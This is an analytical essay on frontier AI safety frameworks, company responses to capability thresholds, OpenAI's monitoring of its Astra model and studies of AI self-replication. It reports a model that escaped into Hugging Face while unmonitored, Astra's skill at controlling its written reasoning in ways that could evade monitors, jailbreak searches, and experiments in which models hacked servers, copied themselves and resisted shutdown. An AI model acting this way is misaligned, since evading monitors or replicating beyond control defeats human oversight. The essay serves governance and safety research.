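Google DeepMind, Google's AI research arm, sets "critical capability levels" for weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation and AI research, and also addresses models that might undermine human control. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework places early-warning tests below those levels. A model that sets off an alert should still be short of the dangerous level, which gives the company time to prepare a response. The 2024 version left the company some discretion over that response. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, a model that reached an alert before the protections were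 ready could lead either to a halt or to "additional protocols", such as more precise tests.

Under the framework, Google DeepMind also aims to share relevant information with the appropriate government authorities if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. This aim is weaker than a duty, and the company itself decides whether the risk is material and whether its mitigations have dealt with it. A government therefore might not hear about a danger that the company believes it has controlled.

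xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set numerical pass marks in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. To be fit for release, a model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons. It must also lie less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that puts a model under pressure to contradict what it otherwise treats as true. Anyone with access to the tests could check these numbers, which is a real advantage over Anthropic's approach. But the pass marks measure refusals and honesty, and leave out how much harm a model could do if someone got past its refusals. A very capable model and a feeble one could get the same score. The honesty mark is also remarkably lenient, since a model could lie in 49% of cases and still pass.

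Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, wrote its framework with the consultancy Concordia AI in 2025 as guidance for any developer. Its yellow lines are early warnings, and its red lines are limits that no model should cross. The lines divide models into a green zone for routine release, a yellow zone for stronger protections and controlled release, and a red zone where the developer suspends release, development or both. The zones make the response easy to understand, but the lines still have to be set at the right level. In the laboratory's own tests in July 2025, most models were already in the yellow zone for persuasion, so that warning does little to distinguish one model from another.

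| Framework | What the developer measures | Triggering level | What follows | Who decides | Who outside is told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Evidence on four threats, with no fixed tests | A judgement that a threshold has been crossed | The company's own plans; a promised delay only in certain competitive conditions | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The public, through risk reports every three to six months; outside reviewers in some cases |
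| OpenAI, 2025 version | Ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement | High or Critical | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too | Leadership, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group | The public, through published test results and incident reports |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Early-warning tests for each critical capability | An alert level below the critical one | A response plan, then mitigations before release | Internal governance bodies | Government authorities, if a material risk remains unmitigated |
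| xAI, August 2025 | Benchmark scores, mostly for refusals and honesty | One in 20 restricted questions answered, or lies half the time | More safeguards before release | Staff named as "risk owners" | Law enforcement, if xAI learns of an imminent threat |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2025 | Tests in seven areas, including hacking, weapons and deception | A yellow line or a red line | Yellow: controlled release. Red: suspension | The developer that adopts it | Depends on the developer |

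### Is imminence a test in any of them?

None of these five frameworks requires harm to be near for a test result to count. xAI's comes closest, but in a separate passage on emergencies. The company says it would notify law enforcement, cut off the accounts involved and, if necessary, shut the system down if it learned of an imminent threat of a significantly harmful event, including loss of control. A benchmark score would rarely trigger that rule, which is about news of an attack or an accident.

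One of Anthropic's commitments applies if it has developed, or "will imminently develop", a highly capable model. "Imminently" here refers to the model's development, not to harm. Anthropic's original 2023 policy mentioned imminent global catastrophe as a reason to relax the rules. Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions, in consultation with governments, if a reckless actor such as a rogue state was about to cause such a catastrophe and AI could help to stop it.

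OpenAI's framework contains something like the last-chance sense of imminence. One of the company's criteria for choosing which dangers to track was that the harm be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people could not fix it once it had begun. But the criterion selects whole categories, such as biological weapons, and doesn't help staff judge how much time they have to act after a particular test result.

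Leaving imminence out makes sense for a system meant to provide lead time. A company that started securing its weights only when an attack was close would be years too late. But a company can't tell from a crossed threshold how fast to act. Some rules do set deadlines, such as OpenAI's 30-minute limit for dismissing a serious alert, but they apply to events during training and use, not to worrying evaluation results.

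### Could an outsider tell that a threshold had been crossed?

SaferAI, a non-profit that rates companies' risk management, scored 12 companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. It used 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, covering how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 52%, so the weaknesses are not limited to the lowest-scoring companies.

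Almost none of the companies' policies set capability thresholds for pausing development. Yet *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists conditions for halting development among the elements that such policies share. Companies are generally willing to say that they would stop if dangerous abilities arrived before the protections against them, but are much less willing to say what result would make them stop.

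SaferAI assessed the frameworks as they stood in 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy. The newer policy would probably do better on reporting and worse on measurable triggers, since Anthropic now prefers a reasoned argument to a list of required controls.

A numerical threshold doesn't remove the need for judgement either. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 put the acceleration of its research below the factor of two that its threshold requires. According to Zinner, METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the threshold had already been crossed, though it agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models was low. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not crossed". But because the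 threshold was numerical, METR could say how close the company was to it. An outsider would find it hard even to start that calculation for a threshold such as "significantly help".

### From a promise to pause to a promise that depends on rivals

Anthropic's 2023 policy contained the clearest if-then commitment in the industry. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explains that the company promised to pause development and release if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The promise applied whatever other companies did, until Anthropic replaced it on 24 February 2026.

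Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning those past the automated-research threshold. First, if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. Second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good. These promises do not cover a model that has crossed only a weapons threshold.

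Neither promise applies if a rival is close behind and careless, which is the situation where people most fear a race and the one the change was meant to address. Anthropic argues that the danger to the world depends on all developers together. If one pauses while the others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models or influence the rest. In terms of the earlier rule, Anthropic is saying that q, the chance that a pause itself leads to disaster, can be large.

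The argument is persuasive, and Anthropic is not alone in making it. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI first confirms that the risk has changed and publicly acknowledges the adjustment. But Anthropic gave up a firm promise because it expected a race, and it conceded in its policy that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

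Critics reply that a company isn't bound by a threshold it can revise whenever a model gets close, and they can point to several changes Anthropic has made. In October 2024 the company downgraded its threshold for autonomous replication to a "checkpoint" that called for more testing. On 14 May 2025 it dropped the requirement that its next level of security stop theft by sophisticated insiders, eight days before it first applied that level to a model. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to rule out with confidence that a model had reached its AI-research threshold, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it rewrote the threshold. In July it narrowed the threshold again, so that steady progress would not count even if it would have been dramatically slower without AI.

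Some of these changes are what a company should make when it learns that a threshold is in the wrong place. Anthropic said that abilities at the replication threshold did not call for the stronger protections. If so, keeping that threshold would have caused false alarms. Anthropic defended the insider exemption by arguing that the main danger was large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, which a few disloyal employees would hardly affect. Both are claims about the danger that outsiders can examine. But the reason for dropping the unilateral pause was about competitors, and would apply however dangerous the model was. The July revision did not free Anthropic from its threshold, since the company declared the narrower version met four months later.

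The new policy does make some kinds of backsliding more visible. If Anthropic decides to go ahead partly because other companies' models are just as risky, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company, must both approve the risk report. When industry-wide risk is high, the company must also publish its comparison with competitors. The company can still pause when no rule requires it, and at the end of November it paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A voluntary pause protects people as well as a promised one while it lasts, but it is harder for rivals and governments to plan around because they can't tell in advance what would start or end it.

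The collective-action argument also justifies only part of what Anthropic changed. It is a reason to make the company's response depend on what competitors do, but not to leave the test unspecified. A company can name the result that would count as crossing a line and still say that its response will depend on its rivals. Anthropic separately argues for flexible tests because fixed ones go out of date, but it could address that problem by naming the deciding tests for each model shortly before running them. The company plans to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

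## What did companies do when a threshold was reached?

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections that it had not applied to any earlier model. Its policy at the time required ASL-3 for a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical background to obtain and use weapons of mass destruction. According to Anthropic's announcement, the policy also required ASL-3 for any model that the company had not yet shown to be far enough below that level of capability. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 under this second condition, called the rule-out standard, because it had not yet determined whether the model needed the protections.

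The evidence was mixed. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one controlled trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while another could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The institute compared seven developers and found no such trial at the other six. But the groups were small enough for one unusually able person to shift the result, and acquiring a weapon takes much more than a good written plan.

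Anthropic also brought in red-teamers, experts who try to get dangerous help from a model. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes the company's finding that they saw "substantially increased risk" in parts of the process of acquiring a weapon. But Opus 4 made critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding. On short computational-biology tasks, it did about as well as Claude Sonnet 3.7, released that February. However, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that some outside testers found it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried before.

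*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, examined whether these tests supported the decision. The tests are weak evidence that Opus 4 could help a novice build a weapon, but Anthropic didn't claim that it could. The decision required only that Anthropic be unable to rule this out, and the mixed results were enough for that.

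The protections included classifiers that block detailed help with biological weapons, rewards for people who report ways around the classifiers, and more than 100 security controls. One control limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the model's weights, so a thief would need a long time to copy such a large file, and security staff would have a chance to notice. Anthropic expected the protections to increase computing costs moderately and to block some questions wrongly.

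Anthropic had the safeguards ready when it launched Opus 4 because it had been building them since at least October 2024. After releasing Sonnet 3.7, which showed some improvement on weapons-related tasks, it decided to apply them to its next frontier model even if it had not yet established that the model needed them. It said it might remove the safeguards if Opus 4 proved to be below the threshold.

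OpenAI followed a similar course. In June 2025, it announced stronger safeguards because its models were approaching the High level in biology. In July, it applied that rating for the first time, to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a web browser and other tools. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Both companies acted because they couldn't rule out the risk, using safeguards they had prepared before they needed them.

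### When the judgement itself became difficult

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. If it could, Anthropic's policy required a written case that identified the most immediate risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explained how the company had reduced them. In a statement on 10 February, Anthropic said that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that such judgements were getting harder to make with confidence.

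Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway. When it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had promised such a report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. This was a sensible way around the problem, because staff may disagree about whether a model can do a junior researcher's job, but they can much more easily tell whether it is clearly better than the last one. The report also took little enough effort that Anthropic could produce it without settling the argument.

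But a report doesn't restrict what a model can do, and Anthropic treated this doubt differently from its doubt about biology. Uncertainty was enough for it to apply the full protections to Opus 4, whereas it judged, less confidently, that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold. Two weeks later, Anthropic adopted a policy that puts less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on assessing overall risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of its safety document for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview.

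### The evidence on Astra

OpenAI had expert assessments and only a few days of test results when it gave notice on 7 August 2026 that Astra might be Critical. It confirmed the rating 25 days later, on 1 September. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that the delay may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking abilities.

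OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort tested, so the test could no longer measure how much further its ability went. Some of the score may also have come from memory. In one exercise, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different flaw from 2024, and used that instead.

A newer and more informative test, Sandbox Bench, has 22 challenges based on the kinds of software that OpenAI uses in its own systems. All but one of the software flaws in them were previously unknown. Astra succeeded on ten challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on one.

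The most important evidence came from long exercises against real software. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and standard tools, and let it use up to 64 subordinate agents. The experts could step in for safety and check the results, but they could not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a widely used browser. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some normal protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate exercise, Astra took less than 12 hours to gain full control of a well-protected operating system, starting from an ordinary user's account.

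Irregular, an outside security company, was less sure how capable Astra was. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in attacking real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. But Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a target with all its defences in place.

The final rating is somewhat open to dispute, because one of OpenAI's two definitions of Critical requires working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems", and the detailed public evidence covers one browser and one operating system. If OpenAI was wrong, it erred on the side of caution. The dispute also mattered less than it would have if OpenAI had waited for proof before acting, because the company had been strengthening its safeguards since 7 August.

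### Two reasons to slow down

OpenAI was already dealing with the Hugging Face break-in when the Astra results arrived. According to Fortune (2026), it learned of the break-in a week after it happened. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that monitoring was not running on the model that escaped. The chief scientist said this was because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do.

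OpenAI's statement of 18 August described the slowdown as a response to both the break-in and Astra. With its later documents, we can distinguish most of the measures that responded to one from those that responded to the other. Several of the measures involve reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success.

| Measure | What prompted it |
|---|---|
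| Stopped its most advanced models running code or using internet-capable tools in research clusters, then reviewed each job before restarting it | Hugging Face |
| Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release | Hugging Face |
| Deactivated an unnamed model that had played a key part in the break-in | Hugging Face |
| Extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Mainly Hugging Face |
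| Paused Astra work that did not meet stricter rules on isolation, access and encryption | Astra's test results |
| Monitored every use of Astra with tools, including everyday use by staff | Astra's test results |
| Held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run until 28 August | Both |
| Limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to vetted users | Astra's test results |

The break-in halted training on several models for two weeks, whereas the Astra finding paused only the work that fell short of the new rules. The broader response to the break-in is reasonable, because the break-in showed a barrier failing, while the test results showed only an ability. Astra was released 27 days after the notice, but the response took longer than that because part of the work had begun before the notice.

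OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against Critical abilities during development, but the company could test for those abilities only once it had a model that might have them, when some of the development was already over. Luckily, the break-in had already forced OpenAI to start tightening security on its research systems. Otherwise, it would have discovered Astra's abilities while running the model on less secure systems.

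### The 30-minute rule and the price of watching

OpenAI's new monitoring starts with small detectors that check the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word). They pass anything suspicious to slower, more capable programs, which examine the model's actions, everything that led up to them and any available reasoning. These programs look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive acts and attempts to defeat safeguards.

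If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This applies the rule-out standard to a single event, since the teams are expected to pause even if nobody has proved that an attack is under way.

Both this limit and OpenAI's 30-minute target for issuing an alert start only after monitoring detects something, so neither would have helped with the model that broke into Hugging Face, which nobody was monitoring. Extending the monitoring coverage therefore probably did more for safety than the deadline.

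Monitoring Astra adds roughly 20% to the computing power OpenAI uses on a task, though the figure varies a lot between tasks. The 20% applies only to the monitored work, not to all of the company's computing.

OpenAI also says the new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". On 18 August, a significant number of Astra jobs had yet to meet them, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment research to the new systems first. That was a good choice, because a pause gives safety researchers more time only if their work continues. OpenAI restarted the large training run four days before it confirmed Astra's rating, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

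### The terms of Astra's release

OpenAI released Astra with different limits for different users. For most people, it refuses nearly all requests to write a working attack. Vetted security workers can apply to Daybreak Blue, a programme that relaxes those limits for defensive work. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a demonstration attack under the ordinary settings and 92% under Daybreak Blue. A stolen Daybreak account would be very useful to a criminal, so individual members must turn on extra account security.

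OpenAI started with a small group of testers and planned to expand access later. Axios reports that the safeguards may also interrupt the wider public's legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security. ChatGPT users may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but a task run through OpenAI's programming interface stops.

OpenAI tested these safeguards heavily. Part of its automated search for jailbreaks used about 200,000 hours of computing on high-end chips, counting only the time spent running the model under attack. The search found new ways to get help with writing attacks, and OpenAI added defences against them. Four outside companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

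The monitoring still had gaps at release. The monitor for unauthorised actions runs alongside the agent, so the agent can do harm before the monitor stops it. For some API requests, the monitor can raise an alert but cannot stop the work.

The monitor also relies partly on the model's written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Astra was much better than Sol at controlling what it wrote there, and could solve much harder problems without writing out its reasoning. These abilities could help it evade monitoring. With limited time, the institute did not complete its tests of how well Astra could be monitored while acting as an agent, so it could not say whether the model would evade monitoring in practice. Because monitoring was one of OpenAI's main protections against Astra acting on its own, there was a strong case for waiting until those tests were finished.

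### Does the rule-out standard wear out?

Whether a company requires proof of danger or proof of safety matters most when the evidence is mixed, as it was for Opus 4. A company that waits for proof of danger goes ahead with its old safeguards in every uncertain case. The rule-out standard requires stronger safeguards unless tests rule out the danger, so the company won't miss a danger merely because the tests were inconclusive. It can still miss one if a test wrongly clears a model, for example because the model hid its ability.

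The drawback is more false alarms, and their number grows as models improve. In the earlier example, where one model in 1,000 is dangerous, a positive test raised the probability of danger from 0.1% to 1.8%. Suppose models get better at answering biology questions until the test flags all the dangerous ones and 90% of the harmless ones. A positive result then raises the probability only from 0.1% to about 0.11%. More models may have become dangerous in the meantime, but this test can't show whether they have.

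Biology seems to be close to the point where a high rating is not very informative about any one model, because even cheap models get it. OpenAI rated Astra High in biology as a precaution, because it passed the company's warning level on three of four tests of laboratory knowledge. OpenAI thinks models may have reached the useful limit of two of those three tests and is considering retiring them. It also gave a High rating to GPT-6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest model in Astra's family. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same chemical and biological protections as its more capable Opus 5.

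OpenAI's scoring of one of these tests adds to the problem. Astra correctly answered 63% of a set of questions on practical weapons-related knowledge, below the warning level of 80%, but it also refused many questions. To avoid underestimating the model, OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, which raised the score to 90%. This is a reasonable precaution, but it means that training a model to refuse more can raise its score above the warning level without any increase in what it knows.

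The safeguards can still be justified. If a protection is practical and most advanced models may need it, a company can apply it to all of them instead of deciding model by model. The standard also still distinguished some models from others. Claude Sonnet 4, developed alongside Opus 4, did not come close to the ASL-3 threshold, and OpenAI rated Luna High in cybersecurity when it had rated Astra Critical.

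If a company ties an expensive or disruptive response to a test result that nearly every new model will produce, it has to keep pausing or start ignoring the result. A better test or a higher threshold can prevent this. OpenAI says that laboratory studies with real people might still change its biology rating. It also has four newer tests for Critical ability in biology, such as predicting how a virus will evolve. Astra fell short on all of them, so the Critical threshold can still distinguish between models.

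Critical is OpenAI's highest level for cybersecurity. Astra's successors will probably be rated Critical too, and the rating will not distinguish a model that is slightly better at hacking than Astra from one that could defeat the safeguards that made Astra acceptable to release.

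## When does an AI copying itself signal danger?

A model that can defeat its developer's safeguards might also copy itself onto computers that the developer doesn't control. OpenAI, Anthropic and METR have all flagged self-replication as a warning sign, Euronews (2026) reports, because systems that can spread may be harder to control. The worrying ability is autonomous replication, in which an AI system obtains computing resources, runs copies of itself on them and keeps them going without human help. An agent that only duplicates a file of weights on its own hard drive is less worrying, because a person can do the same with one command and anyone can delete the duplicate.

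AISI's *RepliBench*, a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), divides this ability into four parts:

- Obtaining the weights, which for a closed model means getting them out of the developer's protected systems. An open-weight model, one that anyone can download, makes this part trivial.
- Obtaining resources, either money or computers.
- Running copies, which means installing the model on a new machine and getting it to work.
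- Persisting, which means keeping access to the new machines and avoiding human control for a long time.

One copy matters little if somebody soon switches it off. Whether the copies multiply depends on how many new working copies each one makes, on average, before people remove it. Epidemiologists use a similar number for infections:

R = attempts before removal × chance that an attempt succeeds

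If R stays below 1, the population dies out, even if nobody tracks down every copy. If R is above 1, the population grows until it runs short of suitable machines. Suppose each copy makes ten attempts to copy itself over its lifetime, and 5% of them work. R is then 0.5, and the population shrinks. If copies survive three times as long, and so make thirty attempts each, R rises to 1.5 and the population grows, although the model is no better at copying itself. A test that ends when the first copy starts running therefore doesn't measure how long copies survive.

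### The early claims

In December 2024, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two models from Meta and Alibaba could replicate themselves, and could use this ability to avoid shutdown and create a chain of copies. The team's follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), found that 11 of 32 systems could replicate themselves.

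The titles overstate what the tests showed. The models already had access to their own weights and to a place to put the copy, so they didn't have to get past a company's security, pay for a computer or keep using one against its owner's wishes. The Fudan work did show that fairly weak models could start a copy of themselves. Simple copying is therefore a poor warning sign of imminent catastrophe, because about a third of the systems the team tested in 2025 managed it.

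AISI's *RepliBench* tested all four parts, but separately, using 20 families of tasks and simulated versions of services such as payment processors. The best model in 2025 scored above 50% on 15 of the families, and above 50% on the hardest versions of nine. The scoring was generous, because a model got credit if any one of ten attempts worked. A model that succeeds on 7% of its attempts will succeed at least once in ten tries about half the time. This scoring is fair for a system that can retry unnoticed, but a failed attempt to steal weights may alert the people guarding them.

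Models did well at renting computers and handling cryptocurrency. They failed completely at faking their way through the identity checks that banks use, and they struggled to get past realistic security around model weights or to set up lasting copies of themselves. AISI says a model that fails any of the tasks probably can't replicate, but passing them all wouldn't guarantee that it could.

AISI's latest published *RepliBench* scores appear to date from the third quarter of 2025. According to AISI, they follow the same pattern, in which the leading models are good at obtaining money and computers but weak at spreading onto the computers and staying there. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still judged that loss of control would require a system to combine several abilities over long periods in the real world, and that no current system could do this.

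### Breaking in, copying and repeating

Three months later, Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research (2026) combined the main steps in a single run. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, they told agents to break into a server, copy a model onto it and start the copy. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered queries.

Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model small enough to run on one data-centre chip, copied itself in 33% of the runs in which it didn't refuse. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% and GPT-5.4 in 33%, but both were installing a copy of a Qwen model, because their own weights stay on their developers' servers. Their runs are therefore not evidence that either could obtain its own weights.

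The improvement was fast. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, had succeeded in 6% of runs, and GPT-5, released that August, in none. Opus 4 gained full control of the server in all 36 runs, but it transferred the weights in only eight and had a working copy in two. Moving about 119 gigabytes to another machine and getting a model to run there was a real obstacle for the best systems of 2025, but mostly stopped being one within nine months.

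Air and colleagues then tested whether the copies could make copies. They started Qwen3.6-27B on a machine in Canada with one instruction. Without further help, it spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with the newest copy making the next one each time. The researchers then stopped it.

A longer series of runs with a larger Qwen model gives a better idea of how reliable this is. Not counting refusals, the model succeeded in 19% of runs at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. The researchers started each step from a working copy. If every copy had only one try, all three steps would succeed in about one of every 1,000 attempts (19% × 9% × 6%).

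But a copy in the wild could try again after a failed attempt. At a 6% success rate, R, the average number of new copies each copy makes, passes 1 after 17 attempts, or 17 hours if each takes an hour. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. On those numbers alone, a copy that kept trying for ten days would have an R of around 14.

The experiment's simplifications probably matter more than any of these figures. Each server had a single easy flaw and no defences, and kept its login details where real web applications rarely keep them. The researchers also told the agent which machine to attack. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck in the real world would be finding servers that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with suitable chips. If only one machine in 1,000 qualified and the pace stayed the same, R would drop from 14 to 0.014, and the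 outbreak would end almost immediately.

The success rate also depends on whether refusals count as failures. The larger Qwen model refused 77 of its 124 first-step runs, and its success rate is 19% if those runs are excluded but 7% if they count as failures. The 19% figure is the right one for judging what a criminal could do, because a criminal can train the refusals out of an open-weight model. Defenders should expect a rate closer to 7% from an unmodified model, though the researchers found that rewording the request could get round the refusals.

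A copy that rents its computer instead of stealing one has to pay for it. The single chip that Qwen3.6-27B needs costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent, or $24 to $48 a day for each copy. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) argues that AI systems could soon fund their own operation, and points to people who already use agents for trading and freelance work. But no copy in the replication experiments earned the money to keep itself running.

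### Fifteen TV boxes

If copies can run only on servers with expensive chips, the servers' owners and the cloud companies have a fair chance of removing them. Anthropic's researchers therefore looked at cheap household devices. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) found that a model with nine billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) could get itself running on eight of nine types of hardware.

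They also split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. The model produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a 300-word answer would take around 17 minutes, which an attacker with stolen devices might accept.

The experiment closest to replication used eight cloud machines set up to behave like Android devices. The researchers started a self-copying program on one machine and tasked it with spreading to the others. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model tested that completed every step, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps but could not complete the full sequence. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) also reports that when small models left notes for later copies, success at the set-up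 task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84%.

Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, replied that the experiment was "engineered to succeed" because the researchers launched the programs, told them to spread and left the machines open to anyone. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) also notes that GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because the imitation devices were too small for it. Switching off that server would have stopped the spread.

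Kurtzer is right that nobody has shown a small model persisting on household gadgets. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) quotes the researchers themselves as writing, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Kurtzer's objections count against treating the result as an emergency, but they are much weaker against the forecast, which depends on how fast small models improve.

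A University of Toronto team built a self-spreading program run by local AI models and concluded that "self-sustaining AI-driven cyber-threats are no longer theoretical", according to Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*.

| Experiment | Did researchers tell the model to replicate? | Did they supply the weights? | Were the defences realistic? | Did the copies persist? |
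|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan University, 2024 and 2025 | Yes | Yes | No | The 2024 study reports avoiding shutdown, but not long survival |
| *RepliBench*, 2025 | Yes, one part at a time | In some tasks; others put them behind security of varying strength | Partly, in simulation | Weakest area; tested apart from the rest |
| Air and colleagues, 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | Unknown; the researchers stopped after three steps |
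| Zhou and Freeman, 2026 | Yes | Yes, from open-weight models | No; the machines required no login | No independent survival; the spread relied on a separate server |

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rated the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative", its lowest grade, because the two studies it assessed pointed in opposite directions. It considered only models available up to mid-2025, so we can infer little from the rating about Opus 4.6 or GLM-5.2. Its wider criticism, that results from artificial tests may not carry over to the real world, still applies to every row of the table.

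### Would a model replicate without being told?

All four rows also concern ability. The evidence on inclination is thinner and harder to interpret. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which over half of the models tested tried to replicate when they had access to a computer cluster and came under operational pressure. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a harsher version of this test, in which an automatic process keeps shutting down parts of the service the agent manages.

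An agent that launches extra copies to keep a service running may only be doing what a competent engineer would do. The copying becomes worrying if the agent exceeds a limit on the number of copies or hides them. AISI reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, even though success on its simplified replication tasks rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

This is reassuring about accidents but much less so about misuse, because a criminal can instruct an AI to copy itself. R doesn't depend on whether the AI or a person initiated the copying.

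### Why the companies stopped using it as a threshold

OpenAI's 2025 framework makes autonomous replication a research category, its label for abilities that could contribute to severe harm but don't yet meet the company's criteria for tracking. As Air and colleagues point out, a result in this category no longer delays a release. Anthropic had already reduced its replication threshold to a checkpoint, and in February 2026 it dropped replication from the ASL-3 thresholds. None of the four thresholds in its current policy mentions replication.

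Anthropic's view that such abilities didn't call for ASL-3 was fair for models that could start a copy but not sustain one. There is also a good argument that replication does no great harm by itself. The outcomes AISI describes range from a very annoying spam bot to costly cyberattacks, and where a copy falls in that range depends on other abilities, such as hacking, that Anthropic and OpenAI do track. A replication threshold at either company also wouldn't stop someone from letting a Qwen model copy itself.

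Self-replication should have its own threshold because, like the theft of a model's weights, it can remove the last good chance to prevent a disaster. Once copies are running on machines that nobody has identified, the developer has no single way to shut them all down.

An AI can also copy itself without crossing the existing thresholds. Qwen3.6-27B spread across three weakly defended servers with far less hacking skill than the level OpenAI calls Critical. A copy on a stranger's server would fall outside Anthropic's sabotage threshold, because nobody there relies on it. Anthropic revised its policy in July 2026, two months after the Palisade results, and left replication out again.

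The early thresholds probably should not have focused on copying. The Fudan results would not have crossed a threshold based on R, measured against ordinary defences, but a model whose copies can outlast attempts to remove them still would.

### From closer testing to an alarm

A result warrants closer testing when researchers told the model to replicate, gave it access to the weights and left the target undefended. The Fudan results and Anthropic's test with eight imitation devices both fit this description. The next test should use a closed network with ordinary security, where the model has to find its own targets and a team of defenders tries to remove the copies. This test requires few enough resources that weak evidence is sufficient reason to run it.

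Developers should strengthen safeguards if each copy makes more than one further copy on average (R > 1) on such a network, if a model copies its own weights out despite realistic security, or if it makes copies that nobody asked for and exceeds a limit it was given. The developer of a closed model can restrict outgoing data and the agent's access to other machines, but the developer of an open-weight model has to run the test before publishing the weights.

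The Palisade results already justify some precautions by others, because the models that spread are free to download. Cloud companies can check who is renting their chips and watch for unexplained transfers of very large files. Device makers can stop shipping products that let anyone connect without a password.

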